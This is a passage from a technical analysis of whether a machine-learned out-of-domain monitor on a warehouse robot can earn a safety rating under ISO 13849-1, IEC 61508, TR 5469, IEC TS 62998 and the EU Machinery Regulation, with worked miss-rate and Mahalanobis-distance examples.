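The risk graph already accounts for how often someone is under the shelf and whether they can step aside, through the exposure and avoidance choices that led to the required level. Including either factor in *d* would count it twice. IEC TR 63161, a technical report on assigning safety integrity requirements, also has separate parameters for demand rate, exposure and avoidance, as the contents list in iTeh Standards' *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* shows.

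The three inputs are assumptions, and less severe ones bring the rate down considerably.

| Hazardous novel events | Missed | Misses that lead to danger | Rate (per hour) | Compared with the PL d limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 8 hours | 5% | All | 6.25 × 10⁻³ | 6,250 times |
| One per 8 hours | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 125 times |
| One per 160 hours | 5% | 1 in 100 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times |
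| One per 2,000 hours | 1% | 1 in 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Half |

In the last row, the rate is within the limit mainly because hazardous novelties are rare. On a robot that works one shift a day, 2,000 hours is about a year, which is close to the low-demand range that ISO 13849-1 does not cover. The designer would also need evidence for all three inputs. They can roughly estimate the miss rate from published tests, but they need data from the site itself to know how often hazardous novelties occur.

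An average miss rate also doesn't show how misses cluster. In UL Solutions' interview *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala points out that a learned model can be made to give the same output whenever it receives the same input, so that a wrong answer is "consistently incorrect". A monitor with a 5% miss rate could therefore miss every film-wrapped carton, rather than 5% of them, if there were 20 equally common kinds of novelty and it always detected the other 19. A warehouse that received a pallet of these cartons would then have a miss at every pick from it.

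### Why a calculated level reveals little about misses

The case against relying on the calculated figure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The calculated PFH covers only random hardware failures.
2. The monitor's most frequent dangerous event is a missed detection with healthy hardware.
3. A performance level that rests on this calculation therefore gives little information about how often the monitor leaves people unprotected.

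ISO's technical report on the PFH calculation confirms in a note that the calculation "addresses random hardware failures only". But it also describes the PFH as the average frequency of "unmet demands upon the safety function". A film-wrapped carton that the monitor misses is also an unmet demand, but the calculation omits it. This omission hardly matters for a light curtain, because a working curtain nearly always reacts when someone reaches through it.

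Whether missed detections are more frequent than dangerous hardware failures depends on the monitor and the site. The better two-channel circuit has 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 2,500 years of continuous running. Suppose the robot meets only one hazardous novelty per year of running and every miss is dangerous. Misses would then be rarer than hardware failures only if the monitor missed fewer than one novelty in 2,500. A monitor that watches for a single, very distinctive change might achieve this, but it is hard to see how one that has to catch anything unfamiliar in a warehouse could.

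The two rates can be compared, even though a broken camera stays broken and a miss may last only a few seconds, because the technical report assumes that someone repairs the function after a hazardous event. A dangerous failure therefore leads to roughly one unmet demand. This assumption favours the monitor, because a technician can replace a broken camera in an hour but finds nothing to repair after a miss. The robot may then go back to the same shelf, where the monitor could miss again.

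The hardware figure is still necessary, because a perfect detector is useless if its camera fails, but it must be labelled as covering only the hardware. A note to the draft of IEC 61508-1 allows the concept of a SIL to apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm even when the standard does not cover the algorithm. A manufacturer could therefore describe the monitor's computer as suitable for SIL 2 even if the learned scoring that runs on it had no rating.

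### Requirements on systematic failures

A performance level also requires measures against systematic failures, and a designer might argue that these cover missed detections. The definition of systematic failure gives this some support, since only a design change, such as retraining the feature network, would enable the monitor to recognise film-wrapped cartons. Hauke and colleagues also list use in the wrong environment among the causes of systematic failure. The IEC's draft standard for safety sensors, *Varnost strojev* (2026) (Slovenian for "safety of machinery"), likewise treats a poor ability to detect objects as a weakness in systematic capability, the measure of protection against systematic faults.

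Bauder and colleagues define a failure as the "termination of the ability of a functional unit to perform a required function". A monitor that could never recognise film-wrapped cartons as out-of-domain has not lost any ability, so missing one is not a failure under this definition. The monitor may still have a fault, depending on the wording of the requirement. If it must raise an alarm in every out-of-domain condition, every miss violates the requirement, and no statistical detector can comply. If it must raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold, missing a carton that scores just below the threshold does not violate the requirement.

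Specifications, reviews, tests and controls on later changes help developers avoid or find mistakes, but they may not reduce the monitor's misses, which is a more serious difficulty than the wording. The monitor's designers deliberately accepted some misses in exchange for fewer false alarms when they chose its threshold, so a flawless development process could still leave the miss rate at 5%.

Classing misses as systematic failures would also mean that IEC 61508-1 does not require a figure for them, so a monitor with a dangerous miss every 20 shifts might still be rated SIL 2. The reply therefore succeeds only if the systematic requirements include a detection test with a maximum miss rate.

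ISO 21448 is more useful here because it treats limited performance as a safety problem in its own right. Developers look for the conditions that expose a limitation and judge the remaining risk against acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. But Madala says it is still an open question how to derive a learned model's acceptable performance from those criteria. He also warns that an overall accuracy of 95% does not show which groups of pedestrians a model detects poorly, and recommends measuring performance separately for different attributes and conditions. For the warehouse monitor, that would mean separate miss rates for film, new carton colours and poor lighting. ISO 21448 does not convert such results into a performance level.

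### Rules for safety sensors

Makers of conventional safety sensors face a similar problem, since a working laser scanner might still miss a black trouser leg. IEC 61496, the standard for light curtains, scanners and other electro-sensitive protective equipment, sets requirements for detection that are separate from the PFH. As IEC summarises them in the 2026 draft, these requirements cover particular technologies and typical indoor industrial conditions. The test objects represent parts of an adult's body in shape and reflectivity, and the standard sorts equipment into types 2, 3 and 4. The manufacturer of the warehouse scanner can therefore state the size and reflectivity of the object it detects, and a laboratory can check the claim with a test piece.

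The out-of-domain monitor does not fit this scheme because it must react to anything that differs too much from the recorded scenes, and a laboratory cannot make a test piece that represents every such difference.

IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) is a more general technical specification that covers sensors of any technology used to protect persons. A 2026 draft would replace it with a full standard; national committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on it. According to the draft's introduction, IEC 61508, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 give too little guidance on how to avoid sensors that cannot detect the specified object under certain environmental conditions. A well-built detector that detects poorly could therefore meet those standards, and the committee responsible for machinery electrotechnology has acknowledged this gap.

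The draft defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies, and a loss of that capability as a failure to detect within those limits. For functions with frequent demands, it sets numerical limits on dangerous losses caused by environmental interference. It also sets minimum probabilities that a sensor's decisions are correct. Its performance classes correspond to PLs and SILs. A sensor therefore has to meet requirements on detection as well as on hardware. The missed-detection rate suggests that a monitor would need to meet both too.

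The detector can in principle be learned, because IEC TS 62998-3, a companion specification from 2023, accepts algorithms based on training data as part of a safety sensor. The manufacturer must use data of assured quality and verify how the data affect detection. The algorithm must conform either to functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 or to standards for systems and software engineering. Tests must represent the intended use. For algorithms that make detection more dependable, tests must also cover objects at the limits of the specified physical properties, such as the darkest clothing that the sensor has to detect.

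A learned person detector could follow this route, but two things make it difficult for the out-of-domain monitor. First, the draft defines a physical property as an "individual measurable property of an object being observed", whereas novelty is a relation between a scene and the data engineers used to build the monitor. The same film-wrapped carton can be novel to one robot and familiar to another. Second, the rules apply within the specified limits of use, but the monitor's purpose is to detect when the robot has left the conditions its designers specified. If the designers had not thought of film, the monitor's limits of use would not include it, and failing to detect it would not count as a loss of detection capability.

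The manufacturer could avoid both difficulties by listing the changes that the monitor must detect. IEC TS 62998-1 covers potentially hazardous objects as well as persons, and a film-wrapped carton that may fall on somebody could count as such an object. According to the companion specification, no known standard gives the properties of these objects, so the manufacturer would have to derive them from research, field data and the risk assessment. The specification's example is a bicycle in a public area, where the car industry has described how reflective the tyres and frame are. For the warehouse, engineers might measure how different films reflect light and then test the monitor with the clearest and the glossiest.

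This would produce a detector for film-wrapped cartons, with a testable limit on how often it misses them. The manufacturer would still have to keep the list up to date. IEC TS 62998-3 warns that small changes in objects or surroundings can be hidden and seriously affect detection. It requires the manufacturer to define how to analyse such changes and whether the training data already cover them. If the supplier switched from clear to printed film, someone would have to notice and repeat the analysis before the robot picked the first carton wrapped in it.

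## Whether the standards allow learned software in a safety function

The general machinery standards do not forbid learned software in a safety function, but by December 2026 none of them contained complete rules for developing it. IEC TS 62998-3 allows sensor makers to use trained algorithms but leaves software development to other standards, including IEC 61508. A manufacturer who wants a rating for the warehouse monitor therefore has to start with the software clauses of the machinery standards, and will probably then need IEC 61508-3, the part of IEC 61508 that covers software.

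### Software in ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061

Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate to enter in a PFH calculation. ISO 13849-1 instead sets requirements for how software is developed. These aim to make the software readable, understandable, testable and maintainable, and they depend on the type of software, the programming language and the required performance level.

Embedded software comes inside a device such as the laser scanner, and the machine builder normally cannot change it. The machine builder writes the application software, for example the rule that a signal from the scanner stops both drives. Builders usually write it in a limited-variability language, connecting ready-made function blocks on a safety controller. A full-variability language such as C++ allows almost any program, and application software written in one has to meet the requirements for embedded software.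 The monitor's scoring program would almost certainly be application software of this second kind.

Up to PL d, developers of embedded software must specify it, design it in modules, test its functions and repeat the relevant steps after every change. For PL c and PL d, they also need quality and configuration management, code reviews, more extensive tests and an analysis of what each change affects. For PL e, they must meet the SIL 3 requirements of IEC 61508-3, but if the two channels run software with different specifications, designs and code, the measures for PL c and PL d are enough.

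The canteen robot's monitor, which needs PL e, would fall under IEC 61508-3 unless its developers produced two different versions. If the risk graph gave PL d for the falling carton, the warehouse monitor could stay within ISO 13849-1, but its developers would still have to review the code, and the standard gives no guidance on reviewing a neural network.

IEC 62061 refers designers to IEC 61508-3 sooner. The current edition (IEC, 2026) sets requirements for several software use cases and specifies how independent the verifiers must be. These clauses suit an application program running on a controller whose maker developed it under IEC 61508. A vision computer that runs a neural network is complex programmable electronics, which IEC 62061 leaves to IEC 61508.

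ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report from the committee for ISO 12100, describes how to include machine learning in a risk assessment, provided the application acts within specific limits (ISO, 2021). Its scope excludes safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors and other safety-related parts of control systems. A designer could therefore use it to assess the warehouse robot's policy, if the policy's limits are clear enough, but not the robot's monitor. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards and AI risks, found a similar gap in ISO/IEC TR 24028, a general report on trustworthy AI. For safety-critical functions, that report only refers readers to classic measures such as light barriers.

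### How IEC 61508-3 grades techniques

The edition of IEC 61508-3 in force at the start of December 2026 (IEC, 2010) lists development techniques in annex tables and grades each one for each SIL. A technique can be highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or have no recommendation for or against it. A developer may omit a highly recommended technique or use one that is not recommended, but must explain why during safety planning and agree the explanation with the assessor.

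The recommendations for structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised, get stronger as the SIL rises. Tests that execute every statement are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2. Tests that take every branch in both directions are highly recommended from SIL 3.

The standard also has an entry for artificial intelligence. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level. Since PL d corresponds to SIL 2, this would count against using a learned monitor on most industrial robots.

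The entry may not apply to the monitor, however. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in the software architecture table beside techniques for recovering from errors and reconfiguring a running system. On a narrow reading, the committee was advising against programs that use AI to repair faults during operation. An out-of-domain monitor detects a condition and triggers a stop but does not repair faults, so on this reading the 2010 edition has no entry for it. TR 5469 somewhat supports this reading, because its commentary on the same table lists checks for shifts in the operational domain under fault detection, a technique that IEC 61508-3 encourages at higher levels. An assessor could still apply the broader reading, and the manufacturer would then have to justify the monitor case by case.

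Some standards outside the machinery sector are stricter. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an article by the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes a requirement from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, for certain general-purpose controllers used for safety. Engineers must configure them so that the system "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". IEC 61508-3 has no equivalent prohibition.

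### Why the techniques do not carry over to trained weights

A manufacturer might accept the extra justification and then apply the remaining techniques to the monitor as if it were ordinary software. This works for the program that loads a camera frame, multiplies numbers and compares the score with a threshold, because that program is ordinary software and a reviewer can check every line. The techniques are difficult to apply to the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine which scenes get a high score.

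A conventional specification consists of separate statements, and an engineer can trace each one to a piece of code and to a test. TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, explains that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces these statements. It gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on a road, for which somebody would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. For the monitor, no document contains a statement from which an engineer could derive an individual weight.

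Engineers also cannot check a feature network by code review. The network may have ten million weights, which would take nearly four months to read at one per second without a break. The reviewer would have nothing to compare them with, because a single weight is neither right nor wrong. The weights also depend on one another, so adding pictures of film-wrapped cartons to the training data may change how the network responds to wet floors. In conventional software, engineers usually keep measures against different risks separate so that they can test each one alone, but they cannot do this inside a network.

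Structural coverage fails in a different way, because it is too easy to achieve. The code for a typical network layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces any negative result with zero. Its only branch depends on whether the result is negative. A layer has thousands of units, so a single camera frame will almost always produce both negative and positive results, which is enough for full statement and branch coverage. Coverage would be the same if the weights were random. Counting each unit's two outcomes separately would be more informative, but 10,000 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes, and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

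An annex of TR 5469 assesses how far each technique in the tables of IEC 61508-3 suits AI. Many of the assessments differ between the code and the trained model.

| Technique | Code that runs the model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing software requirements to safety requirements | As for other software | Sometimes difficult, because the requirement is hard to define |
| Restricted programming languages, coding rules | Applicable | Very difficult |
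| Structured design methods | Applicable | Mostly not applicable to the data |
| Black-box testing | Applicable | Applicable |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable | Applicable, with a target probability and a specified test set |

Techniques that treat the software as a black box still work for learned software, but most that depend on reading it do not. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is possible to some degree but hardly for a whole AI system. The evidence for a learned monitor therefore has to come mainly from tests, and the annex does not specify how many would be enough for SIL 2.

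The annex is unconvincing where it describes stateless design, in which a program's output depends only on its current input, as unsuitable for AI. The warehouse monitor's network is stateless, since it scores each frame independently of earlier frames. Only the rule that requires several high scores in a row needs to store state, and that rule is conventional code.

### Technology classes in TR 5469

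TR 5469 has usage levels for detecting elements, diagnostics, limiters and aids, as well as a level B for AI that engineers use only during development. An AI tool that wrote the source code of the robot's stop logic would be at level B, even though no AI ran on the robot.

The report's second scale is the technology class:

- **Class I** covers AI that people can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
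- **Class II** covers AI for which those standards are not sufficient, but for which developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III** covers AI for which no known methods achieve this.

A table in the report combines the two scales. For class I, developers can apply the existing standards at every usage level. For class II, they need an appropriate set of additional requirements unless the AI is only an aid that cannot affect the safety function. For class III, there is no known solution except to use the AI as such an aid. Under this scheme, a class III monitor could send messages to the shift supervisor but could not even serve as a limiter.

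The parts of one monitor can belong to different classes. In TR 5469's example, a neural network's C++ libraries are class I because engineers can review them systematically, while the deep learning model built on them is more likely class II or III. Tools can differ in a similar way. A developer might train the network with TensorFlow, an ordinary software framework, and then use TensorRT, which the report describes as certified, to convert it into the program that runs on the robot. The certificate covers the conversion and gives no assurance that the original network recognises film.

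For class II, the report divides the work into collecting data, deriving a model from the data and running the model. At each stage, the developers choose desirable properties, find methods that achieve them and set acceptance criteria. They might then combine the results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

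The most concrete guidance is on test data. If the hazard analysis for the warehouse includes film-wrapped cartons, the developers first check that the test set contains them. They then check that it covers reasonable variations, such as clear, printed and torn film, with enough different pictures of each. Finally, they check that the result is stable under irrelevant changes, such as a slightly different camera angle. They must also keep the test data independent of the training data, possibly by having another team do the testing. All of this starts from hazards that somebody has identified, and according to the report, even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

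### The objection to the classes

While TR 5469 was still a draft, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised its technology classes in an article for KAN. They objected that a class depends only on compliance with existing or future functional safety standards, not on the features of the technology. The standards did not yet deal with AI, which was the reason for writing the report. Steimers and Bömer thought the report's chapter on the properties of AI systems would be a better basis, as it covers matters such as how far people can understand a model's decisions and how complex its surroundings are.

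The objection seems right as a description. Two engineers could assign the same network to different classes because they know different test methods, and an unchanged network could move from class III to class II when somebody publishes a new method. The published report does call the properties in that chapter highly relevant to classification, but it attaches this note to the usage level and does not change the class definitions.

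The definitions still have some merit, because an assessor has to decide whether the available methods can support a safety claim, and a list of features would not settle that. A neural network with 50 weights and one with 50 million have the same basic features, but an engineer may be able to analyse the small one completely. The weakness is that the class records the outcome of this judgement and gives little help in reaching it. TR 5469 is a technical report with no binding requirements, so nobody can certify a monitor to it, but the weakness matters more because the next edition of IEC 61508 is set to make the classes part of its scope.

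### The third edition of IEC 61508

The scope clause in the draft of IEC 61508-1 that IEC circulated in 2025 covers class I software algorithms, and covers class II in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that follows on from TR 5469. The clause does not mention class III, so for a monitor in that class, a SIL could apply only to the hardware.

Under the 2010 edition, the manufacturer of a learned monitor has to argue whether an entry on fault correction applies. The new edition would give class II software a defined route, which would be a considerable change for such a monitor.

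However, the route begins with a circular definition. IEC 61508 would apply to class I, which TR 5469 defines as AI that people can develop using existing standards, of which IEC 61508 is the most important. To find out whether the standard covers a detector, a manufacturer therefore has to try the standard's techniques on it and see whether they work, rather than look up its class. The IEC draft of Part 4 adds definitions of the software technology classes to the standard itself. Unless these definitions refer to features of the technology, the IFA researchers' objection will also apply to a binding standard.

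The new edition may also affect learned monitors through its requirements for training tools. The IEC draft of Part 3 includes a normative (binding) annex on confidence in off-line software tools, which developers use before the product runs. Training software seems to be such a tool, since an error in it can end up in the weights. The draft of Part 4 distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which does not depend on any other tool, from indirect verification, which may rely on other tools or on tests after integration. Direct verification is hardly practical for ten million weights, so developers would have to rely on testing the finished network.

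Voting on the final texts of Parts 1, 2 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's project entry for Part 1 still listed it as in development afterwards. Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions, and Part 7 revises the annex on "proven in use". IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June. The 61508 Association, a British group whose members help to revise the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

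The final wording on AI could differ from the draft. According to the list of changes in the voted text of Part 1, the scope clarifies artificial intelligence by "software technology class", so the classes remain. The list does not repeat the sentence about class II and TS 22440.

That sentence matters because TS 22440 was still in preparation in 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, AI experts from ISO/IEC and functional safety experts from IEC are writing it together. It has three parts:

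| Part | Content | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | Project registered on 6 May 2024 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | Project registered on 6 May 2024 |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 |

The dates come from the project entries for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, Part 2 and Part 3. The entries for Parts 1 and 2 show only their registration, and both may have progressed since. A committee draft normally has to pass another vote before publication. If Part 1 is at a similar stage to Part 3, IEC 61508 could be published before the requirements that its class II rules depend on.

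Even then, TS 22440 would not be a separate route to a rating. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the German project to adopt Part 1, describes it as intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards. The warehouse monitor's developers would still need the hardware calculation, the reviewed code and the tested stop circuit. A change to IEC 61508 would not automatically change ISO 13849-1. A manufacturer seeking PL d under ISO 13849-1 might follow TS 22440 voluntarily, as evidence that the learned part meets the state of the art, but would have to convince the assessor that this is sufficient.

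### Classifying three detectors

Three designs for the warehouse monitor differ in how clearly they fit the classes. The first checks whether lighting and speed are within fixed ranges, the second calculates the Mahalanobis distance on fixed features, and the third is a deep autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The classifications below apply the definitions in TR 5469 and are not official rulings.

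| Detector | Numbers fitted to data | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks on lighting and speed | None, or a few limits | I |
| Mahalanobis distance on two measured quantities | 5 | I |
| Mahalanobis distance on 512 network features | 131,840, plus the network's weights | II, possibly III |
| Deep autoencoder | Often millions | II or III |

The range checks might stop the robot when a light sensor reads less than 200 lux or when the base exceeds 1 m/s. Engineers can specify these limits, review the few lines of code and test values just inside and outside each limit. It is debatable whether such checks are AI, but the existing standards apply either way. The checks would remain class I even if engineers derived the 200 lux limit from trials of the policy, because they could still examine and justify it. The class does not indicate how useful a detector is, however, and both checks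 would miss a film-wrapped carton in a well-lit aisle.

The Mahalanobis distance can detect unusual combinations that range checks miss. Suppose that the robot normally drives more slowly in dim aisles, so that lighting and speed have a correlation *ρ* of 0.8. If *a* and *b* are their deviations from the mean in standard deviations, the score is

*s* = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²)/(1 − *ρ*²).

A robot that drives 1.5 standard deviations faster than average in light 1.5 standard deviations dimmer than average gets a score of 22.5, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is unusual on its own. At the same speed in light 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average, the score is only 2.5. A threshold of 13.8 would separate the two cases, and about one reading in a thousand would exceed it if the readings follow a normal distribution.

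This version has five fitted numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance. An engineer can check each of them against the recordings and draw the elliptical boundary of the alarm region. Under TR 5469, developers can treat a model as class I if they analyse and verify its parameters after deriving them from data. They would also have to check the assumption of a normal distribution, which they could do with established statistical methods.

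The formula is the same when the features come from a neural network, but the classification changes. A set of 512 features has 512 means and 131,328 variances and covariances. Engineers can still verify the calculation and check simple conditions, such as having more than 512 recordings, without which the covariance matrix has no inverse, but they cannot say what feature 317 represents or why film hardly affects it.

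Fixing the network's weights makes it repeatable, which helps with testing and keeps the monitor within the table's condition that safety-related AI must not learn during operation, but it does not make the weights understandable. A manufacturer might argue that a network with fixed weights is merely a mathematical function, like a lens with a known shape. The comparison is weak because we can use optics to predict what a lens does to any ray of light, but we have no comparable theory for predicting which features a network will extract from an unfamiliar carton. The distance calculation could therefore be class I while the network is class II at best, and the alarm depends on both.

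The autoencoder compresses a camera frame *x* into a short code and reconstructs a frame *x̂* from it. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error,

*s* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

Developers train the network only on frames from inside the domain and expect it to reconstruct unfamiliar scenes badly, but they have no guarantee that it will. A network that has learned to reproduce edges, shadows and cardboard may reproduce a film-wrapped carton quite well, and the score will then be low.

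The monitor's class under TR 5469 depends on what the developers require it to detect. If it has to detect clear, printed and torn film with a stated miss rate, they can collect test pictures, measure the rate and argue for class II. If it has to detect anything unfamiliar that could be dangerous, they would have to name a method for demonstrating that it does, and TR 5469 does not contain one. An assessor could then reasonably put the same trained network in class III. The manufacturer could then install it only as an aid, and would need another way to stop the carton from falling.

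## Third-party assessment of learned safety components in the European Union

Claiming a performance level is voluntary, but anyone who sells a machine in the European Union has to comply with machinery law. From 20 January 2027 that law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Its Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, which are binding but general. Standards remain voluntary, but if a machine conforms to a harmonised standard (a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal), authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

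For most machines, manufacturers carry out the conformity assessment themselves and then apply the CE mark. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

### The two entries for machine learning

Item 5 of Part A covers safety components that a company sells separately, including software. Item 6 covers systems that a manufacturer builds into a machine. Both apply only where there is "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Item 5 would be relevant to a company that sold the warehouse monitor as a software package, and item 6 to a robot maker that developed its own.

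The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. The notified body can examine one specimen of the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that later units match it. The notified body can instead approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine a single machine, which suits one-off equipment. A design certificate lasts at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

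The same sheets limit the assessment under item 6 to the embedded system. For the warehouse robot, the notified body would examine the monitor's chain and leave the rest of the machine to the manufacturer. For the balancing humanoid, it could hardly avoid examining the learned policy too, because the safe stop depends on that policy.

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. Two of the further conditions fit learned monitors well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. IBF Solutions, which makes software for CE marking, reports that four manufacturers' associations, for construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials handling, asked the EU to postpone items 5 and 6. The amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 left both items unchanged.

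### Which monitors perform a safety function in law

The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure "could result in an increase of that risk". This is wider than Pilz's definition, which requires an immediate increase. A detecting element meets both definitions. A diagnostic, or a limiter that the designer relies on, meets the legal definition because its failure still raises the risk. A designer who has placed a limiter outside the safety function under TR 5469 might therefore still need a notified body.

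An aid with no safety credit falls outside the two items. However, Annex III requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that alerts a remote supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations. The monitor's messages about new packaging would be an obvious way to provide these alerts. A manufacturer that relied on the messages to meet this requirement would find it difficult to argue that losing them left protection unchanged. The robot must in any case perform its safety functions without relying on the supervisor.

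### Requirements on the control system

Several requirements in Annex III affect how a manufacturer can build and maintain a monitor, although the annex does not set a performance level or a maximum miss rate for control systems.

| Requirement | Consequence for the warehouse monitor |
|---|---|
| Faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | A mistyped threshold must not leave workers unprotected |
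| The risk assessment sets the limits of safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a hazardous way | The manufacturer must restrict changes to the threshold |
| The machine must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption and record changes to them | This applies to the network's weights and the stored mean and covariance as well as the program |
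| A log must cover interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload | After an accident, investigators can find out which network was running |
| Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and movement space | The robot needs limits that hold even if its behaviour changes |
| Self-evolving machines must allow recording of data on safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for one year | Novelty scores count, and camera frames may too |
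| It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine | Somebody must be able to restore an earlier version of the monitor |

The record of safety decisions could be small or very large, depending on whether it includes pictures. At ten frames a second around the clock, the monitor computes about 315 million scores a year, or 1.3 GB at four bytes each. A year of pictures would take up about 32 TB if each compressed frame takes 100 kB. An investigator could see from the scores that the film-wrapped carton stayed below the threshold, but would need the pictures to find out why. The text does not specify which data are enough.

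Annex III also requires precautions against falling objects, so the law covers the falling carton regardless of how the monitor works. Its requirements apply under the conditions that the manufacturer foresees and "in foreseeable abnormal situations". A manufacturer might not foresee clear film, but could easily foresee that a supplier will change its packaging. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the design must come as close as possible to meeting it. This provision could be the most important in the annex for a monitor that misses some hazards, and it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

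### What counts as self-evolving

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term ordinarily describes a system that changes its own behaviour, but it is unclear whether the change must happen after the manufacturer sells the machine. The answer matters for three versions of the warehouse monitor.

The clearest case is a monitor that keeps learning, for example by adding each day's frames to its mean and covariance. It is self-evolving on any reading, and the danger is easy to calculate. Suppose that the monitor uses one feature, measured in standard deviations, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an alarm threshold of 10.8. Film-wrapped cartons always measure 3.2, so their score is 3.2², or 10.2, and the monitor misses them. If they make up a tenth of the frames after an update, the mean rises to 0.32 and the variance to 1.82. The score of the same cartons falls to

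(3.2 − 0.32)²/1.82 = 4.6.

An unfamiliar carton that measures 4.0 would have scored 16 and triggered an alarm before the update, but it now scores 7.4 and passes. Annex III requires the manufacturer to prevent such changes, so a monitor like this could learn only within limits that preserve its detection. TR 5469 is stricter, since it allows learning during operation only for aids.

A monitor with fixed weights is the disputed case, and probably the most common one. The testing company Intertek (2025) interprets "self-evolving" broadly, to include a network that learned before sale even if it never changes again. It argues that the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training without being programmed, whenever the training took place. One of its examples is a fixed neural network that detects anomalies in manufacturing equipment, which closely resembles an out-of-domain monitor.

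On the narrow reading, only systems that continue to change after sale count. Intertek presents this reading as a question practitioners ask and names no one who defends it. IBF Solutions comes close to it in an overview that describes the new problem as products whose functions change through self-learning software, but the overview does not discuss fixed models.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If every component based on machine learning were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would be redundant in the two items. Annex III also refers to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's life and to the machine's "learning phase", and a fixed network has neither once it is in use. The preamble Parliament adopted in April 2023, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), describes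 machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous.

The purpose of Part A supports the broad reading, because fixed networks also lack harmonised standards and established methods of risk assessment. However, the broad reading needs a boundary, which Intertek does not provide. It would be odd to require a notified body to assess the Mahalanobis distance on lighting and speed, which has five checkable numbers, but not a 200 lux limit derived from the same recordings.

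The narrow reading would mainly help robot makers that build their own monitors, who could then assess the whole machine themselves. A company that sold a fixed monitor separately might still need a notified body, because Part B of Annex I lists "logic units to ensure safety functions". Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

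In the remaining version, a technician recalibrates the threshold on site, for example raising it because the robot stops too often in a second, dimmer warehouse. On the narrow reading, this alone would not make the monitor self-evolving, because the monitor has not changed itself. If the monitor calculates the new threshold from local recordings, it could plausibly be described as "partially self-evolving". Either way, the manufacturer has to set a permitted range for the threshold in the risk assessment, test the miss rate at the top of that range and lock the software against higher values.

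A recalibration that the manufacturer planned is not a "substantial modification" under the Regulation. An unplanned one could be, if it raised the risk so much that the robot needed a new protective device and changes to its safety controls. A warehouse operator who made such a change would take on the manufacturer's legal obligations for the robot.

### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, and one of its drafting subgroups covers AI-powered safety functions. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" in that subgroup, which led its chair to write a base proposal for the others to comment on.

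The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation still had no approved chapter on AI by 11 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's expert group had endorsed four chapters six days earlier. One covers protection against corruption and the log of software versions, which will help with the monitor's stored data, and the others cover seats, vibration and overhead power lines. Even a finished AI chapter would not settle the legal meaning of "self-evolving", because the guide is not binding, as the Commission confirmed in *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A manufacturer of a fixed monitor who wants to avoid a dispute would therefore plan for assessment by a notified body.

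### The move out of the AI Act

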